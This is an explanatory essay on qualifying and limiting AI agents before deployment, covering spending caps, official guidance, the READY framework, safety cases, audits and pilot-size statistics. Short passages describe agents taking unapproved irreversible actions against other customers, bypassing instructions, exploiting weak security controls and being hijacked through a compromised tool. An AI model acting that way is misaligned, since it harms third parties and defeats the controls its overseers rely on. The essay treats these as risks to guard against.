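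A cap on payouts doesn't limit data leaks either. One reply could reveal another customer's address without any payout. Read-only access doesn't prevent leaks, since an agent can leak whatever it can read. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 69% of the deployed systems retrieved confidential or sensitive data. It is safer to keep the data away from the agent. In another of IMDA's case studies, the data company Terminal 3 runs a payroll agent that never receives salaries or bank details. A sealed hardware environment does the calculations and gives the agent only reference codes.

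An agent can also harm people other than its user. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* describes an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to achieve what its user had asked for. The user had not explicitly approved this, the agent could not reverse it, and a spending cap would not have prevented it.

The cap can itself cause harm. If fraudsters use up the $2,000 by ten in the morning, the agent stops paying and honest customers have to wait for a clerk. The retailer could also limit how many customers the agent serves each day. Fewer people could then be treated badly, but the agent could still do just as much harm to each of them.

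### What official guidance recommends

Two sets of official guidance from 2026 recommend strict limits, but neither treats them as sufficient. One is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint advisory guidance that six national cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released on May 1 (CISA, 2026). It recommends against giving agents "broad or unrestricted access", especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and adds that "organisations should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Until standards and evaluation methods mature, the agencies want organizations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

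Read literally, the sentence about low-risk tasks would rule out most refund agents, because customer records are sensitive. But the same document recommends human approval before high-impact actions and a phased deployment with increasing access and autonomy, which would be odd advice if agents were only meant for trivial work. It can therefore be cited to support either strict limits or gradual expansion. The Australian agency's later advice on agents in cyber defence is closer to gradual expansion. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports that the agency recommends that autonomy increase "only as confidence and assurance measures mature".

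Singapore's government launched its governance framework for agentic AI on January 22, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The current version dates from May, with an update in June. Compliance is voluntary, but organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

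IMDA recommends giving agents "only the minimum tools and data access" that a task requires. It also advises organizations to "prefer deterministic rather than non-deterministic limits, and bound by design". This means software should block a forbidden tool, because an agent may ignore an instruction not to use it. A person should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have. IMDA also says that some risk will always remain and that each organization has to decide whether it can accept that risk, but the framework does not set a threshold for how much is too much.

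### Pressure to widen the limits

Every limit makes the agent less useful. Suppose customers make 60 valid claims a day, averaging $40 each, for a total of $2,400. The agent reaches its $2,000 cap every afternoon, and a clerk has to finish the work. A manager raises the cap to $3,000. In December, claims double and the manager raises it again, to $6,000. In January, nobody remembers to lower it. The worst possible daily loss is now three times what it was under the original cap, although nobody has learned anything new about the agent.

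Joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describes a hypothetical organization that gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. The organization does this to reduce friction, and reviews the permissions only once, at the start. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's decisions. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits all of the agent's access, and approves payments without setting off an alert. The logs look normal because a trusted agent approved the payments.

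Approval fatigue also leads people to widen permissions. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) expects this problem to be worse with agents than with older software, partly because of pressure to keep the agent useful. Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents and found that most either asked for approval very often or left the decision to an automated reviewer that users could barely see or control.

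*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, warns designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, since it may only reflect fatigue. The paper also describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some participants wrote policies in advance about which consequences to allow, while others approved each action or left the review to a model. The written policies blocked less overreach than either alternative. This is a problem for the view that limits can replace judgment, although a dollar cap is much easier to write correctly than a policy about consequences.

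In practice, people's trust in an agent affects the limits they set on it. Familiarity with the agent was one factor in permission decisions in the study by Salerno and colleagues. The user study in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that people became less willing to grant permissions after an agent made mistakes. That is sensible, but it suggests that an agent whose failures are rare and severe could accumulate many permissions before its first failure.

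### Combined permissions and workarounds

Two permissions that are safe separately may be unsafe together. Suppose the refund agent may change a delivery address and may also send a replacement for a lost parcel. A fraudster could use both to have a replacement for a $900 laptop sent to a new address, and the refund cap wouldn't apply because the agent never pays a refund. An agent with 10 permissions has 45 pairs to check, and one with 20 has 190, not counting longer sequences. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may chain tools in ways nobody anticipated, turning minor errors into major ones.

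IMDA suggests mapping how untrusted data, such as a customer's message, could move through the whole system. It also describes how the drug company MSD, by default, confines each vendor's agents to that vendor's own platform, because nobody may have tested what they do across several platforms. MSD loses some useful automation this way, but has far fewer combinations of agents and platforms to check.

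The joint guidance notes that agents may also bypass instructions to achieve their objectives. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) added that an agent's ability to exploit software flaws or weak security controls can increase the risk of unsafe actions. This weakens the claim that a deployer can ignore the agent's character, because a limit that would stop a careless agent may not stop a capable one looking for a way past it. The deployer can reduce the risk by enforcing limits in systems the agent cannot change, and by attempting forbidden actions before launch to check that they are blocked. A telecommunications architect interviewed by Bosch and colleagues also wanted AI-generated safeguards kept separate from the AI-generated code they check, for the same reason that developers shouldn't be the only people to test their own work.

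### Widening as a recorded decision

Defenders of limits can reply that raising a limit is at least a visible decision. Somebody has to change it from $2,000 to $6,000, and the payment system can record who did it and when. If a clerk gradually stops reading the agent's proposals, there may be no single event for an auditor to find. IMDA wants organizations to record delegations of authority clearly, and the joint guidance recommends logging changes to privileges, auditing them regularly and prohibiting agents from changing their own privileges.

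This is a good reply for spending caps, as long as somebody reads the log. It works less well for permissions that spread without a formal change, as when other agents start to rely on the procurement agent. It also assumes that people decide deliberately, which someone clicking through the fortieth prompt of the day probably doesn't.

Expiry dates would help with the cap that nobody lowered in January. Terminal 3's human resources director reauthorizes the payroll agent each month, with a ceiling of base salaries plus a margin, so last month's ceiling doesn't carry over by default. A retailer could let December's $6,000 cap lapse at the end of the month and require a manager to give a reason for renewing it. If the retailer could no longer comfortably lose $6,000 every day, a good reason would have to include evidence of how often the agent is wrong.

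## The case for formal qualification before autonomy

A manager who wants to keep the $6,000 cap can cite a quiet December, but almost any month short of a disaster would seem to support renewal if nobody decided beforehand what results would justify it. Supporters of formal qualification would have the retailer first write down what the agent may do and how often it may fail, then test the agent against those limits on cases that nobody used to set it up. If the agent fails the test, it still needs the clerk's approval.

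The case for formal qualification rests mostly on how people handle evidence. A team that has spent six months building an agent wants it to work. If the team can choose the success measure and the cutoff after seeing the results, it can usually find a combination that the agent passes. Drug regulators address the same temptation by requiring companies to name a trial's main outcome before the trial starts. Writing the claim down also lets an outsider check the work and a later manager see which facts the decision depended on.

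A success test can also count wrong refusals, which a spending cap misses.

### How READY qualifies an agent

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a procedure with explicit formulas. Its framework, Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment (READY), qualifies an agent together with the people who check its work.

The deployer first defines the workflow, meaning a type of work and the population of cases it covers, such as all the refund requests a retailer receives in an ordinary quarter. It then defines a success test, which marks each finished case as a success or a failure. The test can require more than the right answer. For example, a retailer might fail the agent for paying the correct amount without looking up the order. Finally, the deployer lists the oversight policies it would consider, each of which specifies when a person steps in to approve, correct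 or take over the work.

Reliability, R, is the probability that a randomly chosen case ends in success under a given oversight policy. Cost, C, is the average cost per case, including both the agent and the people. In the simplest kind of policy, the agent finishes every case and states how confident it is. Software accepts the result if the confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise sends the case to a reviewer. Then:

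R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

C = k + r × (1 − c)

Here c is the share of cases the software accepts, a is the success rate among those cases, and h is the reviewers' success rate on the rest. Running the agent costs k per case, and a review costs r.

Suppose a refund agent decides 80% of requests correctly. The retailer accepts the 70% of decisions in which the agent is most confident, and 90% of those are right. Clerks decide the other 30% of requests and get 95% of them right. The overall share of correct decisions, R, is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.95, or 91.5%. If the agent costs 10 cents a request and a clerk's review costs $1, the average cost per request, C, is $0.10 + 0.3 × $1, or 40 cents.

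A second agent might also be right 80% of the time, but with stated confidence that is unrelated to whether it is right. Its accepted decisions would be right 80% of the time wherever the retailer set the threshold. To reach the same 91.5%, the retailer would have to send about 77% of requests to clerks, and C would be 87 cents. The two agents would get the same benchmark score, but the second would cost more than twice as much to use at the same reliability.

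Given a reliability target, Y, the deployer uses a development set of cases to choose the cheapest policy for which R is at least Y. A threshold that did well on those cases probably benefited from some luck, so the deployer freezes the policy and tests it on a second set that wasn't used to choose it. The policy qualifies only if the lower 95% confidence bound on R reaches Y, which is stricter than requiring the estimate to reach it. If the policy fails, the deployer may not adjust the threshold and retest on the same cases.

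A $5 mistake and a $5,000 mistake count equally in R. Where the difference matters, READY allows an additional limit on severe losses, such as a cap on the average loss in the worst 1% of cases. This limit is much harder to test, because the worst 1% of 375 cases is only about four cases. When the sample is too small, Chatrath and colleagues recommend reporting insufficient evidence rather than relaxing the limit.

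### The clinical-audit study

Chatrath and colleagues tried the procedure on a benchmark of clinical audits. In each case, an agent gets a patient's record and a question, such as whether an intensive care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent has to find the time of the scan, compare the patient's earlier and later creatinine levels (a blood measure of kidney function), check for long-term dialysis and apply the clinical definition. It answers yes, no, or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", and gives its confidence as a percentage.

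The study covered 16 systems and 750 cases, split at random into 375 for choosing the policy and 375 for testing it. No clinician reviewed the cases that the policies sent for review. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right.

GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of the development cases and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To qualify at a reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. Sonnet 5 was also right more often on the cases its policy accepted without review. The published percentages imply that it accepted 264 of the 375 test cases and was right on about 84% of them, while GPT-5.4 accepted 228 and was right on about 78%.

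The difference comes from how well each system's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Sonnet 5 was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4 and the 50% expected by chance. Across all 16 systems, this ability had almost no correlation with accuracy, so a retailer can't infer it from an accuracy leaderboard.

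The table shows the share of test cases that five of the systems sent to review at three targets. "Failed" means the frozen policy did not qualify.

| System | Accuracy alone | Review at 71% target | Review at 76% target | Review at 80% target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 0.8% | 22.4% | 37.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 12.0% | 29.6% | 41.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 12.5% (failed) | 39.2% | 59.2% |
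| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 1.1% (failed) | 10.9% (failed) | 37.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 33.6% | 100% | 100% |

GLM-5.2 best shows why the procedure is useful. It tied for the highest accuracy and needed by far the least review at the 76% target. Its estimated reliability on the test cases was 76.2%, so a team judging by the estimate alone would have approved it. But the lower bound was 72.5%, so the policy's true reliability could have been several points below the target.

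This kind of failure was common. When Chatrath and colleagues chose policies that only just met the target on the development cases, 46% qualified on the test cases. When they aimed five points above each target, 95% qualified. Because the test is deliberately strict, some of the policies that failed it did truly meet the target, but a deployer who skipped the test could not have known which policies fell short.

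Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five distinct confidence values on the development cases, so there were few thresholds to choose from. It could meet the higher targets only by sending every case to a person, so it qualifies there only in a formal sense. With so few thresholds, the amount of review can jump from one target to the next, which makes review at any single target a noisy way to compare systems.

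### Higher targets and missing methods

At a target of 76%, nearly one audit in four could be wrong, which few hospitals would accept for anything that affected a patient. At a target of 85%, people had to review more than 90% of every system's cases.

Much of that result comes from two choices in the study rather than from the agents: the five-point margin and the assumption that reviewers are right 90% of the time. Because of the margin, a policy had to reach 90% on the development cases to be a candidate for the 85% target. The systems' accepted answers were never more accurate than the reviewers, so a policy could reach 90% only by sending nearly every case to them. Without the margin and the confidence bound, Sonnet 5's estimated reliability on the test cases reached 85% with 29.6% of cases reviewed, and GPT-5.4's with 59.2%. The assumption about reviewers also rules out any target above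 90%, however good the agent is.

If reviewers were instead right only 80% of the time, nine of the 16 systems would have to send every case to review to qualify at the 76% target. Reviewers may also do worse than usual on these cases, because the policy selects those on which the agent's confidence was lowest, and they are probably harder. READY can calculate the lowest reviewer success rate at which a frozen policy still qualifies, and a hospital could check whether its clinicians meet it. At the 76% target, that rate was 80.5% for GPT-5.4 and 67.7% for Sonnet 5.

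The definition of success matters about as much. In 21.9% of runs, the agent made a serious process error, sometimes despite reaching the right verdict. When Chatrath and colleagues counted those runs as failures, the average share of cases needing review across all targets rose from 53.0% to 69.8%. In their appendix, they describe Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 as undeployable under this stricter definition, but their results show both qualifying at 76%, with 41.6% and 46.9% of cases needing review. The gap between the two models' review rates shrinks from about ten points to five.

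Chatrath and colleagues work at Scale AI, which sells evaluation, and several of them helped build the benchmark. A finding that accuracy scores are not enough to choose an agent is good for that business. But they did publish results that went against their expectations. For comparison, they had tested a cruder policy that always sent "indeterminate" answers to review, thinking it would waste reviewers' time. On average it needed slightly less review than the policy based on confidence alone, 48.9% against 53.0%. The retailer should probably try an equivalent rule, sending every claim about damaged goods to a clerk, before paying for anything more elaborate.

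The driver-assistance architect raised a more basic objection with Bosch and colleagues, that formal methods can't yet support the claims that matter most. The objection seems right for a target of one failure in a hundred million hours. Testing alone would take about 300 million hours without a failure to support that claim, which is 10,000 cars driving day and night for more than three years.

Engineers can try to divide the problem. A consultant on underwater vehicles in the same study thought that meeting a customer's wish for one-button autonomy would mean breaking the project into 250 testable parts. Each test is then feasible, but the parts still have to work together. If each part worked 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, and a mission needed all 250, the mission would succeed only 78% of the time.

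A refund agent with a 2% error threshold is much easier to qualify, because a few hundred cases can show whether it meets the threshold. So the objection is strongest for agents that could kill people or bring down a critical system, and weak for most office work.

### Updates, delays and the supply of cases

Any result from READY applies to a particular version of the agent. Chatrath and colleagues therefore record what they tested, including the model, the tools and the success test, and distinguish three kinds of change. If the deployer changes only its target or its estimate of review costs, it can recalculate the policy from the existing results. If it changes the success test, it can rescore the saved runs, as long as they contain the necessary information. But if the vendor changes the model or the agent gets a new tool, the deployer has to rerun the cases and repeat the qualification.

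Rerunning an agent on old cases mostly takes computer time. Fresh cases with known answers are harder to get, and a deployer needs them because it will gradually fit its policy to any test set it keeps reusing. A retailer with 60 refunds a day collects 375 new cases in about a week, but a hospital would need clinicians to work through several hundred patient records. Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed didn't have even one test set.

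The procedure also offers little protection against an opponent who adapts. It relies on future cases resembling the test cases, and a fraudster who finds an excuse that always works will change the mix of cases by using it repeatedly. Chatrath and colleagues say that qualification does not guarantee the same reliability after such a shift. They recommend monitoring after deployment but leave its design to others.

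Waiting also costs money. If disputes take 60 days to surface, the retailer can't label its cases reliably until then. At 60 refunds a day and $1 a check, it pays clerks $3,600 over that period, and most of that is wasted if the agent turns out to be good. Suppose instead that the agent gets 6% of refunds wrong, at $50 each, and that clerks would have caught the errors. Releasing it early would lose $180 a day and save $60 in checks, for a net loss of $120 a day. After 30 days, that loss would equal the $3,600 cost of waiting.

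Which mistake is worse depends mainly on how quickly the retailer would notice a bad agent. If it would notice within a week, it could reasonably skip the formal test and rely on a cap. A hospital that might not notice for a year has a much better reason to wait.

### A safety case for the refund agent

A statistical test covers only part of what the retailer needs to know. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It can combine a test result with other kinds of evidence, and it should list what would defeat the argument. A small one for the refund agent might look like this:

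| Part | Content | What would defeat it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim | From March 1 to May 31, the agent may pay refunds of up to $50 without approval. This will cost less than having clerks check them, and one exploited flaw can't cost more than $10,000 | Failure of either argument below |
| First argument | A $1 check on a refund of at most $50 pays for itself only if more than 2% of refunds are wrong, and the agent's error rate is lower | Wrong refunds that cost more than the amount paid |
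| Evidence | Clerks rechecked 600 randomly chosen decisions that nobody had used for tuning and found 5 wrong. With 95% confidence, the rate is below 1.8% | Later disputes that reveal more errors; overpayments that the clerks missed |
| Second argument | The agent can pay out at most $2,000 a day, and the finance team reviews payments every five days | Another route to the money, such as sending replacement goods |
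| Evidence | The payment system blocked 50 attempts to exceed the limits, including some by a second copy of the agent | A later change to the payment system |
| Assumptions | Spring refunds resemble the sample; the vendor does not change the model; finance carries out its reviews on time | A surge in fraud, a model update or a missed review |

Writing the argument down helps when something changes. Suppose the vendor updates the model. The evidence about the error rate no longer applies, but the payment system still blocks payments above the limits. The retailer could lower the daily cap to $500 and keep the agent running while clerks check a new sample. Without the written argument, the retailer could more easily overlook the update, or switch the agent off when a smaller cap would have been enough.

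The example also concerns only the retailer's money, so an agent that wrongly refused hundreds of customers could satisfy every line of it. A reviewer who looked only for errors in the table would probably miss this gap, because everything in the table could be correct.

### Safety cases that confirm what people already believe

The classic warning about safety cases is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case, completed not long before, was meant to find hazards like the one that destroyed the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) concluded that the people responsible had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because the type had flown for some 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork to document that belief, and left many of the hazards it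 listed open or unclassified.

Haddon-Cave's criticism applies to informal trust as well, since the complacency came from a long operating record. But the safety case made things worse by making that complacency look like an engineering result. Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases renamed "risk cases" so that their writers would look for danger. A retailer's safety case deserves similar suspicion if its managers have already announced the agent's launch date.

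OpenAI has been building safety cases into its own work. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which the company published in September 2026, describes them as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk". OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for doing well on tasks. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company acknowledges that matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new behavior can emerge at each new level of capability.

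*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a news report by 卜, describes the process. After the training team writes its case, another team member looks for weaknesses in it and writes a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. The company should also have a plan ready to pause every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into effect internally when it published them.

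A dissenting report directly addresses the Nimrod problem, and a retailer could copy the practice cheaply by paying a clerk for a day to argue that the refund agent isn't ready. It only partly solves the problem, because the dissenter and the senior leaders all work for a company that wants to finish its training runs. According to 卜, OpenAI also makes the leaders of a run directly responsible for its safety case and considers this in their performance reviews. That helps only if the company rewards people for stopping a run as readily as for completing one.

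By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for research, use by the company's own staff, and release. A model has to pass a review before it moves from one stage to the next. This is formal qualification applied to the model's developer, and the staged release resembles the gradual approach. However, OpenAI's safety cases cover the risks of training and releasing a model, not whether an agent built on that model reads a retailer's returns policy correctly. The retailer would still need its own safety case for that.

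### Independent audits, in grades

A company can bring in outsiders to counter its bias toward its own conclusions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in November in which four organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. The protocols address the usual threats to an auditor's independence with rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication. Assessors working on site may be able to check claims they would otherwise have to take on trust, but they depend on the company for access.

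Readers of an audit need to know how deep it went. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, proposes grading audits of the leading AI developers on four AI Assurance Levels, defined in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026). The lowest level is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous verification that should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive its auditors. At every level, auditors would need secure access to information that the developer does not publish.

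The grade describes how much confidence an audit can support, so a company could receive a very bad report at a high level or a very good one at a low level. This helps buyers, who might otherwise give a two-week review the same weight as a year of monitoring. The top of the scale is still largely a research goal, because nobody has established how to verify the claims of a developer determined to deceive. A retailer buying a refund agent is much more likely to see a commercial certificate, such as SOC 2 or AIUC-1.

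### Readiness scales

Deployers that can't write a safety case for every agent may prefer a standard scale. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), an independent technical report, proposes five readiness levels. A level 0 agent stays in a sandbox. A level 1 agent can look up and summarize approved information, and a level 2 agent can prepare actions for a person to approve. A level 3 agent carries out limited actions by itself, within enforced rules. Level 4 adds continuous monitoring, periodic review and records detailed enough to reconstruct each decision.

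The levels resemble other autonomy scales, but Sure ties them to evidence. An evaluator scores the agent's controls on 12 dimensions, such as authority, tool safety and behavior when something goes wrong. A score of 1 means the control depends on people doing it by hand, and 2 means the company has documented it but doesn't enforce it consistently. At 3, software enforces the control as the agent runs. At 4, the company also monitors it and can prove afterwards that it worked. An agent should score at least 3 on every high-risk dimension before it goes into production. In Sure's example, an agent that can initiate refunds needs more evidence than one that summarizes public help pages.

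In one of Sure's examples, an agent prepares a $75,000 payment to a supplier when company policy requires extra approval above $50,000. The evaluator checks that the payment has no effect until the approval exists and that the system records why it held the payment. The evaluator then adds the approval and runs the same request again to see whether it goes through. This is a good test because the second run would catch a system that blocks every payment.

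However, the scale measures controls and sets no maximum error rate, so an agent could stay within its authority, keep perfect records and still misjudge one refund in ten. The examples are also invented, including the company's improved scores after it adopts the framework, so they illustrate the method but don't test it.

Good scores on a scorecard can also hide a bad one. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) proposes an index that combines scores for the agent's behavior, the instructions and information it works with, its legal compliance and the company's governance. The index uses a geometric mean, which penalizes uneven scores. Three scores of 90 and one of 30 have an ordinary average of 75 but a geometric mean of 68. Since 68 could still be enough to pass, Bousetouane adds hard blocks, so that a critical safety failure, for instance, prevents approval whatever the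 agent's average.

Bousetouane tested whether the index could predict failures on unseen test cases in healthcare and finance, and reports that it separated riskier setups from safer ones. But the same software ran those test cases and implements the index, and Bousetouane is affiliated with ProofAgent.ai, the company behind it. Predicting failures in one's own tests is easier than predicting incidents at a customer's business.

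Bosch and colleagues doubt that a single ladder of levels is the right model. They had earlier published a five-level maturity model, but abandoned that approach after their interviews because companies with the same overall level could differ in almost everything that mattered. In the model they now propose, controls should fit the authority that the agent has. A higher level is not automatically better, because too few controls create danger and too many create friction for no benefit. On this view, the retailer that wants its agent to refund $20 orders has no reason to aim for level 4.

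### Use in practice

Safety cases are routine in parts of aviation and nuclear power, but deployers of office agents rarely do anything comparable. READY has an open-source implementation and one published study, which replayed saved runs and involved no reviewers. It has not yet been used to qualify an agent whose work a person can interrupt partway through. Policies that allow interruption are harder to test because each intervention changes what the agent does next, so the deployer has to rerun the agent for every policy it considers.

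Some deployers already use parts of this approach. Utah's prescription pilot, for example, measures how often physicians agree with the agent. A retailer could start with something smaller by setting aside a few hundred old refund requests and choosing an acceptable error rate before running the agent on them.

Chatrath and colleagues have good evidence that careful testing changes which agents pass. But as with the gradual approach, nobody has yet compared incident rates between deployers that formally qualify their agents and deployers that don't.

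## What a successful pilot shows

Many deployers will never run a test as formal as READY's. They will try an agent on real work for a few weeks and remove the human checkpoint if nothing goes wrong. A pilot with no failures is evidence, and simple arithmetic gives an idea of how much.

### An upper limit on the failure rate

Suppose the refund agent decides 250 refunds, clerks check every one, and they find no errors. If the agent gets a share p of refunds wrong, it gets any one refund right with probability 1 − p, and n independent refunds in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual convention is to rule out any p that would produce a clean pilot less than 5% of the time. The highest p that survives is the 95% upper limit:

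(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For pilots of 50 cases or more, this is very close to 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that limit, for an agent taking 2,000 actions a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 2.95% | 59 |
| 250 | 1.19% | 24 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 6 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.6 |

A pilot with a thousand actions and no failures is still compatible with an average of six failures a day, or about 2,200 a year. That is the worst rate the pilot has not ruled out, and the agent may well do much better.

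The retailer also has to use the same unit, either actions or refunds, when it counts failures in the pilot and afterwards. If each action fails 0.3% of the time and a refund takes ten actions, about 3% of refunds will contain a failure.

A short pilot is often enough when errors are cheap and common. The retailer that breaks even at a 2% failure rate needs 149 refunds without an error to put the upper limit on the agent's failure rate below 2%. At 60 refunds a day, that would take three days.

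How much the pilot should change a manager's mind depends on which failure rates the manager considers plausible. Suppose the manager thinks the agent is equally likely to fail 2% of the time or 0.1% of the time. An agent with the lower rate is about 120 times as likely to complete 250 refunds without an error, so after an error-free pilot the manager can be 99% sure of the lower rate. If the two possibilities are instead 0.1% and 0.01%, the same result raises the manager's confidence in the lower rate only from 50% to 56%.

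### Rare, severe failures

Suppose one refund in 100,000 leads the agent to expose the whole customer database, which costs the retailer $1 million. That adds an average of $10 to the cost of each refund, ten times the price of a clerk's check. A pilot of 1,000 refunds would miss the problem 99% of the time. The retailer would need about 300,000 clean refunds to bring the upper limit down to one in 100,000, which would take almost 14 years.

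Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made the classic version of this argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They concluded that no feasible amount of testing could show that a system met a requirement such as one failure in a billion hours for flight-control software. They also showed that someone who starts with no view about the failure rate, and then watches a system run for some period without failing, should give it only about even odds of running for the same period again without a failure. By that reasoning, a retailer with 1,000 clean refunds and no other information should expect roughly a 50% chance of at least one failure in the next 1,000.

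Simulated refunds would be much faster to run, but somebody has to invent them, and rare failures often come from situations nobody thought of. Blocking the agent's access to the customer database is usually easier than showing by testing that the agent will never leak it.

### Utah's first 250 patients

Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals has a threshold of this kind. MedBound Times' *Utah Becomes First State to Launch AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, after which the AI would handle that class autonomously. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's signed agreement with Doctronic is less demanding. Physicians review every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy for only the first 250 patients in total, across all 192 drugs. Those drugs span at least nine classes, so the reported rule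 would have required at least 2,250 reviews.

The contract sets no fixed number of renewals, since one patient may renew several drugs. Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026) pointed out that nothing in the contract indicates that prior review continues in phase two. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in phase two, which doesn't match the contract. In phase three, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month.

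If the first 250 patients produced one renewal each and no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 1.19%. At that rate, phase two would send out about 12 bad renewals among its 1,000 patients before a physician saw them. If both phases were clean, the limit would fall to 0.24%. Monthly sampling would then be a weak check for the remaining failures. With 1,000 renewals a month, a 0.24% failure rate and a 5% sample, the sample would include a failure only about one month in nine.

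The state's phases matter more than usual because federal regulators seem unlikely to add their own. The Food and Drug Administration has signaled it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

The results so far include failures, though it is hard to say how many. In the 9% of recommended renewals where physicians disagreed with the AI, they had asked for more information, and a second physician then reviewed the case. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one physician found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. This count favors the AI, because a second physician could approve a renewal that the first had questioned, but renewals that the first had accepted did not get a second opinion. Even if only the remaining 3% were failures, 8 failures in 250 renewals would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 5.7%.

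The State of Utah made a better comparison in *Healthcare AI*, its slides for the medical board, which show that physicians agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. This suggests that much of the 9% is ordinary professional disagreement. However, the agreement rates could be the same even if physicians disagree with each other mostly about judgment calls while the AI makes a few bad mistakes. The state found that the disputed cases generally carried mild risk, which is some evidence against such mistakes.

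About seven months after the contract was signed in October 2025, physicians were still reviewing every renewal, but the pilot had already led the state to remove one drug from the list, clarify the process for others, and tighten the requirements on health records and continuity of care. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) show members discussing a working group with the AI office in June, and the office has since set one up. These changes are a good argument for piloting, since the state found problems it could not have learned about from an error rate.

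In October, Utah also authorized an AI system to issue initial prescriptions for acne, with doctors reviewing every case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026). *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) covers four pilots, by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI. Doctronic's results are weak evidence about initial prescriptions, because a renewal starts from a treatment that a clinician has already chosen. Doctronic's contract had a 12-month term and could be extended once, by up to another 12 months.

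### Where the bound's assumptions fail

The formula assumes that later cases will resemble those in the pilot. With 250 patients and 192 drugs, many drugs will come up once or never. If a drug comes up ten times without a problem, the upper limit on its problem rate is still 26%. Doctronic left injectable drugs off the list for safety and hopes to add some once the system has proved reliable, but a problem-free record with tablets would be weak evidence about injections.

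Doctronic's application to the state extrapolated even further from its evidence. It cited a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which the company's AI and clinicians agreed on the treatment plan 99.2% of the time and the AI produced no "clinical hallucinations", roughly, invented medical information. Zero in 500 gives an upper limit of 0.6% on the hallucination rate, but that limit applies to urgent care, which is different work from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood-pressure drug for another 90 days.

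Another problem is that the renewals may not be independent. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come back almost immediately for a second or third prescription. Each patient's renewals rely on the same medical history, so if the AI misunderstands it once, it will probably do so again. In the extreme case where 250 renewals come from 50 patients and each patient's renewals all succeed or fail together, the retailer's formula should use 50 trials, which raises the upper limit from 1.19% to 5.8%.

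Failures that occur together also do more damage than you would expect from the average rate. An agent that takes 2,000 actions a day and fails 0.3% of the time might make six mistakes every day, or it might work perfectly for most of a year and then get every action wrong on the day a supplier changes a data format. A one-week pilot would probably reveal the first pattern and miss the second.

Someone also has to notice the failures. If clerks catch only half of the agent's errors, a pilot with no recorded errors supports an upper limit on the error rate that is about twice as high, or 0.6% after 1,000 trials. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) explains why agents are harder to check than most software. Several answers to the same request may be acceptable, so a tester can't always compare the output with one right answer. An agent may also fail silently,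 and the effects of an early mistake may appear only many steps later. Some failures are visible only in the record of the agent's steps. For example, someone who read only a loan agent's decision wouldn't notice that it had approved the right applicant without checking their income.

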